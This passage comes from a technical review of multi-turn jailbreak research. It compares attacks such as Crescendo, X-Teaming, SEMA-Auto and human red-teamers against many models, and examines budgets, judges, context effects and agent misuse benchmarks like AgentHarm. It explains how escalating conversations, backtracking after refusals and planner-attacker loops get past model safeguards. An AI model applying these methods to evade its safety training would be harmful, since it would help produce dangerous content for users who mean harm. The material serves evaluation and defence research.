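4. Otherwise the reply stays in the history. A judge scores how fully it achieves the goal, a second judge checks the first judge's reasoning, and the attacker receives the result.

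The second judge is there because GPT-4 sometimes found that a reply did the task but still did not mark it as a success, citing a breach of the safety rules.

Russinovich and colleagues gave Crescendo ten independent runs per goal, with ten rounds in each run. In their published algorithm, a refused question uses up a round, so Crescendo can send at most 100 messages per goal. Crescendo is partly a cross-session search, because backtracking removes refused questions from the target's conversation history.

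On 50 AdvBench requests, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4, and it succeeded at least once in ten runs for 98% of requests. PAIR, also with ten runs, succeeded in 40.0% of runs and at least once for 76% of requests. The difference was larger against Gemini Pro, where Crescendo succeeded in 82.6% of runs and PAIR in 33.0%.

Crescendo also worked on a model protected by Circuit Breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allowed ten turns and ten backtracks per attack, and its judge rated 54.2% of attacks successful. Circuit Breakers' developers had reported an average of 3.8% for unfamiliar single-turn attacks. The two figures come from different tests, and the later study found that its automated judges didn't always apply the study's definition of success. The weakness isn't specific to conversations, since Nasr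 and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack broke Circuit Breakers on every behaviour.

### X-Teaming

Crescendo's attacker improvises each question. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, have a model plan the conversation first:

1. A planner (GPT-4o) writes several plans for each behaviour. Each plan has a persona, a setting, and an outline that leads turn by turn from a neutral topic to the goal. The planner reads its earlier plans so that it can make the new ones different.
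2. For each plan, an attacker (the open model Qwen 2.5 32B) opens a conversation and writes messages based on the plan, the history and the scores so far.
3. A verifier, also GPT-4o, scores every reply from 1 to 5. A score of 5 counts as a success and ends the attack.
4. If a reply scores lower than the one before it, an optimiser rewrites the message, using the verifier's feedback, up to four times.
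5. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

With the usual settings of 10 plans and 7 turns, the attack can send the target up to 310 messages per behaviour, assuming that the optimiser tries each rewrite on the target. For two Claude models, Rahman and colleagues raised the limits to 50 plans, 10 turns and 5 rewrites, which increases the maximum to 2,750 messages. Successful conversations took only about four turns on average.

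X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and, with the larger budget, on 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4o both guides the attack and judges whether it worked, so the search stops at the first reply that GPT-4o overrates. *SEMA-Auto* makes this criticism of attacks with a judge inside the loop. *X-Teaming* did check GPT-4o's verdicts against the HarmBench classifier, and the two agreed 84.5% of the time.

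They also varied the turn limit in attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B with extra multi-turn safety training. With ten plans and no optimiser, success rose from 19.5% at a limit of two turns to 92.7% at eight, then fell to 87.8% at ten. These percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 behaviours. The fall is then only two behaviours and could easily be chance, but the rise is far too large for that. Longer conversations also give the attacker more queries, so this experiment alone can't show how much of the rise comes from the conversation history and how much from the extra attempts.

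### Human attackers

Human testers produced the result that did most to draw attention to multi-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 HarmBench behaviours. Each tester had 30 minutes per behaviour and could not see the others' attempts. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to confirm each success. The researchers compared the results with those of six automated single-turn attacks, both individually and by counting how often at least one of the six worked.

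| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (the method behind Circuit Breakers) | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary reports that human attackers reached success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single digits. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but not of RR, where humans stayed well below 70%, or DERTA, where automated attacks also did well. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, and Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human rate.

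The comparison changes both the number of turns and the kind of attacker. A skilled person with half an hour might also have beaten the automated attacks if limited to single prompts. Li and colleagues found that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but nobody told the testers to keep their attacks short, so we can't tell from this how many of those behaviours needed a conversation. They suggest that future work restrict testers to one turn. The testers also had no message limit, but two of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights, which the testers did not.

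The public dataset Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks contains the successful attacks, with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. It includes attacks on a model trained to forget hazardous biology, where humans recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the rate of the six automated attacks combined. The 30-minute limit did not apply to that test because the testers had no technical training in the subject and found the questions hard.

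### When the multi-turn score is lower

In May 2026, Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, published a much larger comparison, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). It tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single-turn prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the models. Its single-turn figures for the Nova models are calculated from the published gaps.

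| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
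| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Conley and Chang call the two evaluations paired, but this seems to mean only that every model was tested on both. They sort the single-turn prompts into types such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the multi-turn attacks into categories such as murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. They don't say whether the two sets share behaviours. The gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn results therefore mixes the effect of the conversation with that of the topics. Topics alone probably can't explain the whole pattern, because a harder set of topics should push all the gaps in roughly the same direction, and the gaps differ by up to 90 points.

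The two success rates may also measure different things. Conley and Chang list 1,456 conversations with about 4.8 attacks each, and calculate the multi-turn rate over attacks. If an attacker needs only one success in a conversation, the rate per conversation could be much higher than the rate in the table.

Even so, the results for the three Nova models are a reason not to assume that every multi-turn test is harder than every single-turn one. Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models might have encouraged that assumption because, according to the news site Digit, it found multi-turn rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates.

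The negative gaps are consistent with the argument that a conversation can only help the attacker, because that argument is about the best conversation available and Cisco measured one particular collection. An attacker who can choose either method will use whichever works better for each behaviour, so on a shared set of behaviours their success rate is at least as high as the larger of the two scores. Against Nova Lite, an attacker who can send the single-turn prompts can achieve a 63.61% success rate on those behaviours, however badly the multi-turn attacks do.

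A multi-turn attack can also fail in ways that a single prompt can't. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "intent drift", in which the conversation moves away from the harmful goal. For example, if the model deflects an early question towards ethics, an attacker that builds on each reply may follow it there and end up with a harmless discussion, so the attack fails without the model refusing anything.

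An attacker with several turns can also succeed before the last turn and then continue the conversation. *SEMA-Auto* scores attacks in two ways, by judging only the last reply and by counting a success at any of the first ten turns. GOAT, an older escalation attack, succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B by the first measure and 66.7% by the second. The second measure is closer to the risk because a real attacker would stop once they had the answer. A low multi-turn score based only on last replies may therefore mean that the attack continued after it had succeeded.

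### Results from 2026

Song, Liu and colleagues published *MultiBreak*, a large benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, in May 2026. It has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests, more than twice as many as any of the four earlier datasets they compared it with. They produced the scripts by repeatedly training models to write conversations, testing the conversations on several target models, and keeping those that worked.

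Song and colleagues sent the scripts to three small open models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini. A single attempt succeeded on 67.7% to 83.3% of scripts with Llama Guard as the judge, and on 26.6% to 80.4% with GPT-4o mini. With ten attempts per script, the success rate was at least 88% with Llama Guard and at least 78% with GPT-4o mini. These are shares of scripts, and each request has almost four scripts on average, so an attacker who tried every script for a request would have a higher success rate.

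The two judges disagreed most about a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where one attempt succeeded on 83.3% of scripts according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o mini. People who checked a sample agreed with Llama Guard 77.2% of the time and with GPT-4o mini 13.4%. But Llama Guard flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless, so neither judge's figure is very reliable. The judges were much closer on GPT-4.1 mini, at 74.8% and 80.4%.

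Song and colleagues also report that conversations beat single-turn prompts by up to 44.8 points on the same kinds of request. Cisco's study lacks a controlled comparison, and this one is biased towards conversations. A request entered the benchmark only if somebody had found a working conversation for it, but the single-turn prompts, which another attack generated, apparently didn't have to pass that test. Nobody has measured the size of this bias.

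None of these five models is among the most resistant, but *SEMA-Auto*, from October 2026, tested some that are. Its attacker is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to read each reply, write the next message and decide when to stop, with a limit of ten turns. The researchers trained a separate version against each resistant model. The table gives the share of 159 HarmBench behaviours on which a single conversation succeeded. The HarmBench classifier judged only the last reply.

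| Attack | GPT-oss-120B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack (one fixed disguise, single-turn) | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Crescendo | 47.2% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| X-Teaming | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| SEMA (scripted, trained on the target) | 61.6% | 40.9% | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| SEMA-Auto (trained on the target) | 80.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 38.4% |

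Crescendo and X-Teaming work less well on newer models. X-Teaming's success rate was 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the budgets and judges also differed. Even on the same model, GPT-4o, its rate was 94.3% in its developers' test and 52.8% in this one. Testing GPT-5.4 with Crescendo alone would have given a success rate under 10%, when another multi-turn attack could succeed more than half the time. A multi-turn score is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, as a single-turn score is, and it can be just as loose.

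SEMA-Auto's success depends on training against the target. The researchers report that attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did poorly against these four models. The success rates for one conversation therefore don't count the many training queries already sent to the target, which a provider might notice. After training, allowing ten conversations per behaviour instead of one greatly increased success, to 91.8% on GPT-5.4 and 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

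Microsoft researchers produced much of this evidence, including Crescendo, SEMA, MultiBreak and SEMA-Auto. Mark Russinovich co-invented Crescendo and co-wrote *SEMA-Auto*, so the low scores *SEMA-Auto* reports for Crescendo don't come from a rival group. *PLAGUE*, from outside Microsoft, describes a framework that divides each conversation into three phases. It reports success rates of 81.4% on OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% on Claude Opus 4.1, with StrongREJECT as the judge.

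### Scripted conversations are still static

MultiBreak uses multi-turn prompts but fixes every message before the test, so it is a static prompt benchmark in the sense used here and does not cover adaptive attackers. The model generates new replies in each test, and these affect its later replies but not the attacker's next message. If the model refuses the second message, the benchmark still sends the third, which may ask for more detail about an answer the model never gave.

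This is a particular problem for Crescendo, whose messages often refer to something in the previous reply, such as the second item on a list. That item may differ with another model, or with the same model on another day. Russinovich and colleagues say this is one reason a dataset of adaptive conversations is hard to build, and they recommend running the attack live.

A benchmark could store the original replies along with the messages, so that the tested model only has to continue the conversation. The messages would then make sense, but the history would contain replies that the tested model didn't write and might never have written. This would test an attacker who can forge the model's replies, which ordinary chat users can't do. The public version of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks can't be used this way because Li and colleagues removed the replies for safety reasons.

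Song and colleagues replayed the human messages from that dataset as scripts. All the original conversations had succeeded against a model with a special defence. Against an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, a single replay of each script succeeded 48.8% of the time as judged by Llama Guard and 51.2% as judged by GPT-4o mini. The change of model and judge may explain some of the failures, but there was also no human to adapt the messages when the model replied differently.

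Scripted attacks can still be strong. SEMA writes all its messages before the conversation starts, yet it beat Crescendo on all four resistant models. But it transfers less well to other models than SEMA-Auto, which can react to replies. With both trained only on Llama 3.1 8B, SEMA succeeded on 73.0% of HarmBench behaviours against that model and 43.4% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while SEMA-Auto succeeded on 77.4% and 66.7%. The ability to react to replies probably explains part of this difference, though the two attackers' training also differs in other ways.

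Developers can also train a model on a particular style of conversation, just as they can on a list of single prompts. SafeMTData is a safety-training set built from the conversations of ActorAttack, another multi-turn method. After Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on it, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%.

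## Does the multi-turn gap come from the conversation or from extra search?

When an attacker gets an answer through a conversation but not through a single prompt, the earlier turns may have made the model more likely to comply. But the attacker also sent more messages and could read each reply before writing the next one. PAIR and TAP have both advantages without holding a conversation with the target model, so a high multi-turn score alone doesn't show that earlier turns make a model more likely to comply.

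Suppose an attacker sends up to $k$ messages, and message $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$ if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-p_t).$$

Extra attempts increase $k$. Feedback increases the later values of $p_t$ by helping the attacker write better messages, and it can do this even if each message starts a new conversation. Context also increases $p_t$, but only if the model's input includes the earlier turns.

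If the gap comes from the conversation, a message should work more often at the end of a conversation than on its own. If it comes from extra search, an attacker who sends the same number of messages in fresh conversations, and reads every reply, should do about as well as one who sends them all in a single conversation. The cleanest control would keep the attacker, the number of messages and the judge the same, and change only whether the target can see earlier messages. The attacker would have to know whether the target can see them, because asking how the family makes "it" is useless if "it" is a soup mentioned only in an earlier message that the target can't see.

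Many published comparisons lack this control. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated multi-turn attack, reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and suggests that long conversations weaken the model's defences. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.65^5$, or 88%. Real repeated attempts would succeed less often, because every attempt fails for some behaviours, so context may still have helped, but we can't determine whether it did from the two percentages alone.

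*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes the budgets roughly equal by limiting PAIR to five queries and each conversation to five turns, but the attacks still differ in how they write their messages.

### Budgets and judges

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much multi-turn scores depend on the test settings. They rebuilt five attacks from five interchangeable modules. The strategy module sets the overall plan, such as a persona or a series of topics. Prompt generation writes the messages, either in advance or in response to the target's replies. Prompt refinement rewrites a message that has failed, and flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. The evaluation function judges the replies.

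They ran each attack on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. They then allowed at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the percentage of behaviours on which each attack succeeded against GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten interactions, three judges |
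|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

X-Teaming normally opens a new conversation with another plan when one fails, so part of its published success comes from searching across conversations. Limiting it to ten interactions with no restarts lowered its success rate by 16 points on GPT-4o, and from 56.6% to 31.8% on GPT-5. Under the same limit, ActorBreaker, which can also start over from a different angle, lost more than half its successes on both models. Crescendo did about as well with ten interactions as with its original budget.

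The judge mattered even more for some attacks. The success rate of Foot-in-the-Door, which asks for slightly more at each turn, fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, while X-Teaming's fell only from 87.9% to 72.6%. The 17.6% may be too low, because requiring unanimity discards any success that one judge misses. A lenient judge may also have ended some Foot-in-the-Door attacks before they got a harmful answer. Still, applying both controls moves Crescendo from fourth of the five attacks to first.

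These controls don't separate the effect of context from the effect of search, because all five attacks are multi-turn and Zhang and colleagues didn't give a single-turn attack the same ten interactions. Crescendo's good result with a small budget could mean that context accounts for most of its success, or that it searches efficiently.

They did find that attackers can succeed more often with the same budget. When they replaced Crescendo's prompt generator with one from another attack, success fell substantially, while changing its refinement or flow control usually mattered less. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the controls, both base each message on the model's earlier replies. An attack combining Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. All three attacks are multi-turn, so a large part of the improvement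 probably comes from better search.

### Changing the history but not the last message

A more direct way to test the effect of context is to keep the final message the same and change what comes before it. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with STAR, an attack that frames a conversation around a professional role. Reordering the earlier exchanges or removing some of them substantially reduced compliance with the final message. Adding a refusal to the history also reduced compliance, especially when the refusal came near the end. The number of attempts can't explain these differences, since the final message was the same each time.

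This is good evidence that context matters, but it doesn't tell us how much of the multi-turn gap context explains. STAR had built the conversations to lead up to the final message, so almost any change to them was likely to make them less effective. More history also didn't always produce more compliance, since keeping the last two exchanges worked less well than keeping only the last one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed the conversation history, so that STAR sent repeated single-turn queries to Llama 3 8B. STAR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell by 25.5 points from 94%. They cite the drop as evidence that isolated prompts can't explain multi-turn failures. The drop does show that history contributed, but STAR apparently still succeeded on nearly 70% of behaviours without it.

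Turning off STAR's retries cut success by 19.7 points, nearly as much as removing the conversation history. But this drop doesn't measure the value of extra attempts alone, because turning off retries also leaves the target's refusals in the conversation. STAR normally replaces them with harmless substitute replies before continuing, which requires an interface that accepts an edited history.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* studies how context affects a model's internal activations. The researchers manually ran five successful Crescendo attacks against Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers. They then fed the final harmful reply back through the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. A small classifier, trained on the model's activations for harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges, labelled each token of that reply.

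The classifier labelled fewer tokens harmful as the history grew, even though the reply didn't change. The sharpest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. The same happened in the original Llama 3 8B. This would help explain why a defence trained on single-turn examples can miss an answer in a conversation that it would catch in a single turn. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the classifier may be detecting some other difference between conversations and its training examples. Five attacks are also too few to estimate how common the effect is.

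They also pasted each conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. This suggests that the text of the conversation matters, and that splitting it into separate turns makes little difference. But an attacker who starts with a single prompt would have to write the model's replies, so the researchers don't consider this a practical attack. Someone who has already run the conversation can paste in the replies.

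### Memory on each side

Jain and colleagues come closest to the control described above because they vary the attacker's memory and the target's memory separately. In their benchmark, one language model attacks another that has a job such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and targets, which gives nine pairings. They ran each pairing five times in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 battles.

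By default, a battle is a cross-session search that lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success. The defenders have no tools and take no actions. An attack succeeds if the defender's output contains something forbidden, such as a protected password or approval of vulnerable code.

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
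| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Across all three defenders, success rose from 0.3% in the first round to 5.1% by round five, 9.0% by round ten and 11.4% by round fifteen, and it was still rising when the battles ended. Accumulated context can't explain this increase, because the defenders never had any. The increase is this large partly because the researchers revised the scenarios to allow successful attacks to emerge over several rounds. On other tasks, the first round might account for a much larger share of the successes.

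Repeated attempts alone don't seem to explain it either. In a smaller experiment with 15 attempts per battle, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none of 36. The *CoER* experiment described earlier found a much smaller benefit from feedback, but its attacker had been trained and had only three attempts. Jain and colleagues used general-purpose models, which may need the replies to work out what to try next.

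The experiment covered only three scenarios and four pairs of models, with three battles per combination for each type of attacker. Zero wins in 36 battles is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. In two of the 13 wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, so 11 may be a fairer count. The difference is still too large to explain by chance.

In the next experiment, the defender could remember the earlier rounds. The attacker's instructions came in two versions, one for a defender that forgets and one for a defender that remembers. The table shows how many battles the attacker won.

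| Attacker's instructions | Defender forgets | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for fresh conversations | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| Written for one long conversation | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

With the first set of instructions, the defender's memory reduced attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%, the opposite of what we would expect if a growing history always weakened the target. When the attacker's instructions were matched to a defender with memory, success fell further, to 14.8%. With those instructions, the defender's memory may have helped the attacker, which won eight battles against a defender with memory and two against one without it. But a difference of six battles could easily be chance.

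The fall from 31 wins to 17 comes almost entirely from one scenario, in which the defender extracts action items from a meeting transcript. There, the attacker won 13 of 18 battles when the defender had no memory and only 1 of 18 when it did. In the other two scenarios combined, the attacker's wins fell from 18 to 16. These results are therefore weak evidence that memory usually protects a model, especially since all the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.6.

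Refusals are one plausible reason why memory sometimes helps the defender, because STAR's results suggest that a refusal in the history makes further refusals more likely. The attack in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. When a message makes no progress, it deletes the exchange from the target's conversation but keeps a short note of what failed and why. Crescendo does much the same with refused questions.

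They tested which parts of the design mattered, giving every version the same query limit. The full attack, which deletes failed exchanges from the target's conversation but keeps them in the attacker's memory, succeeded within five runs on 51.1% of tasks. Leaving the failed exchanges in the target's conversation reduced this to 35.6%. Deleting them from the attacker's memory as well gave 36.1%, and telling that attacker why each attempt had failed raised success to 48.3%.

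These percentages average two benchmarks, one of which apparently has only 15 tasks, so a single task there changes the average by more than three points. Even so, a difference of about 15 points at the same budget is hard to explain by repeated sampling alone. *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues, however, that resampling may account for much of the success of multi-turn attacks. Novikova and colleagues answer this with their memory results, but leave for future work a comparison with repeated single-turn attempts at the same budget, which would be a much stronger test of that explanation.

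### How much of the conversation a successful attack needs

An attacker may need a long conversation to find a working attack, but only a few messages from that conversation to repeat it. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measure this difference in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* by removing messages from the beginning of an attack and sending the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target writes new replies.

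Let $q_1,\dots,q_j$ be the attacker's messages up to turn $j$, and let $v_j$ be the judge's score for the attack at that point. If sending only the last $k$ messages gives a score of $\tilde v_{j,k}$, the effective horizon is

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that the researchers accept. Dividing by $j$ gives the share of the messages needed. If the last two of five messages reach the original score but the last one alone doesn't, the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4.

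For successful attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6, so roughly half the attacker's messages were enough. This was true both for X-Teaming and for TROJail, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The largest sample, 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.51.

For two-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so these averages imply that the last message was enough on its own in about 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail. A single-turn benchmark could have included those messages if someone had already found them.

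The attacker may still have needed the conversation to write those messages. Suppose an attacker asks about a family's winter meals, and the model mentions a barley soup that a grandmother used to make. The attacker then asks for the grandmother's barley soup recipe by name. That request might work in a new conversation, but the attacker couldn't have written it without the earlier reply.

A training experiment supports this interpretation. TROJail normally rewards every message in a successful conversation equally. Wei and colleagues reduced the reward for messages before the effective horizon, and the resulting attackers did better in all nine combinations of target model and benchmark, by 6.9 points on average. When they removed that reward completely, the attackers did worse than with the original rewards in four of the nine combinations. The attackers apparently still learned something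 useful from the early messages, even though a replay could succeed without them.

The measured horizon may be too short, because the measure uses the shortest sequence that passes its replay, and a short sequence can pass by luck when the target's replies vary. The measure is also undefined when no replay reaches the original score, which probably leaves some of the more fragile attacks out of the average. A different judge or a larger $\epsilon$ would also change the result.

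Unneeded history can also make an attack harder to continue. On 159 HarmBench behaviours, Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns. Returning to the highest-scoring point with its full history raised the success rate by an average of 10.5 points across six models, compared with 17.4 points when they kept only the messages needed to reach that point. Finding the shorter history takes extra replays, so the two methods used different numbers of queries. Still, like the STAR result with the last two exchanges, this counts against the idea that a target simply becomes weaker as the conversation gets longer.

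### Turning conversations into fixed prompts

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes M2S, a method for turning a finished conversation into a single prompt. It applies M2S to the 537 conversations in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, putting each conversation's user messages into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short Python program. The prompt asks the model to respond to every item in order and leaves out the model's original replies, which cuts the average length by 60%.

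The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first with the original messages sent as a conversation and then with each kind of single prompt.

| Target | Conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Python | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
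| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

The paper's main claim is that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points. That figure comes from the last column, where the attacker gets three attempts, one with each single-prompt format, instead of one. Individually, the formats beat the conversations in only six of the 12 comparisons, once by just 0.1 points. The same problem affects the claim that single prompts are better at getting past Llama Guard. Each format alone got past it less often than the conversations did, and the single prompts did better only when the best of the three was counted.

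The conversation column is also a weak baseline. The conversations were scripted replays, and the judge scored only the final reply of each one, whereas the single prompt's response covered all the messages. The results show that many attacks people found through conversation keep working as single prompts, at least on these older models, but not that a single prompt is as good as a live human attacker.

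Some tactics stop working when a conversation is converted into a single prompt. Ha and colleagues found that telling a model to carry on from its refusal seemed to depend on the conversation, which makes sense because a single prompt contains no earlier refusal. Other tactics, such as adding irrelevant instructions as a distraction, became more effective in a single prompt.

Stored attacks succeed less often when replayed against a different model. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful battles and saved all the attacker's inputs up to and including the one that worked. They then ran each sequence three times on each of three models, starting a fresh conversation for every input. The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) on the model the attacker had originally beaten, compared with 44 of 372 (11.8%) on the other two.

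About a third of the replays failed even on the original model, although every sequence had worked once before. Transfer also varied widely between models. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, but attacks found on Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. More than half of the 62 sequences came from battles against Gemini, so the overall transfer rate depends heavily on how well attacks found on Gemini transfer to other models.

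The same trials show how much a stored set penalises the model on which the attacker found the attacks. GPT-5.4 failed in 19.4% of all its trials, but in 7.3% excluding attacks found on GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same kind of exclusion lowered the rate from 10.8% to 2.7%.

Some attacks that began as conversations can be rewritten as single prompts or short scripts, and including them makes a static set harder than a list of plain requests. But the set contains only the results of the search that found them, so a tester who wants to know what an attacker could discover on a new model has to run the search on that model.

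## What do tool-using agents add to the risk?

An agent can send an email, delete a file or pay a bill, while a chatbot can only write text. A model's score on a chat benchmark is therefore not a lower bound on the risk from an agent that uses the same model.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an agent can search a family's email and manage their files. The user asks the agent to send a neighbour the photos from a street party.

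1. The agent reads the task and chooses a tool call, in this case a search of the inbox for the neighbour's name.
2. Ordinary software runs the call. A search leaves everything as it was, but other calls, such as sharing a folder, change the state of the files or accounts.
3. The result, here the neighbour's email, comes back as an observation and joins the agent's context.
4. The agent chooses its next call in light of everything so far, or stops and reports to the user.

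Write $u$ for the task, $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ for the tool call and $o_t$ for the observation it returns. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{agent}}\left(\,\cdot \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}\right), \qquad (s_{t+1},\, o_t) = E(s_t, a_t),$$

where $E$ is the software that runs the tools. A malicious user attacks through $u$ and any later messages. A third party attacks by changing $s_t$, for example by sending an email or editing a web page, and the attack reaches the model when a later observation contains that text. The user also sees the agent's replies and often its tool calls, whereas a third party may learn nothing unless the agent does something visible from outside.

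An agent can cause harm through a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose a user asks an agent to share a folder of party photos with the whole street, and the next day asks it to tidy up by moving all loose files into that folder. If one of those files contains the family soup recipe, the neighbours can now read it. The recipe never appears in the agent's messages, so a judge that reads them one at a time will find nothing wrong. The judge would have to check who can open the file after the second action, and a benchmark made of prompts and replies has no files to check.

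### Misuse by the user

In misuse, the person who gives the agent its task wants the harm. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 tasks of this kind, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Versions with less detail or an added hint bring the total to 440. Each task needs between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are simulated, so a search returns a prepared result and no email is actually sent.

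For each AgentHarm task, a grading program checks a list of conditions, such as whether the agent called a payment tool with the right card number, and gives partial credit. The harm score is the average mark, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the agent completed half the tasks. A model judge decides only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The user sends only one message, so AgentHarm is a static prompt benchmark even though the agent takes several steps in response.

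The table shows results, in percent, for five of the 15 models. The template is a jailbreak that Andriushchenko and two co-authors had developed for chatbots, slightly modified for agents.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, template | Refusals, template | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 13.6 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5 | 85.2 | 68.7 | 16.7 | 82.0 |
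| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7 | 78.4 | 56.1 | 3.5 | 64.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 | 91.2 | 4.3 | 92.0 | 38.6 |

The last column gives a rough upper limit on what each agent could do. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 38.6% on harmless tasks, so its low harm score reflects a lack of skill as well as many refusals. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.9% on the harmful tasks it accepted, about the same as on the harmless ones, so the jailbreak didn't make it a worse agent.

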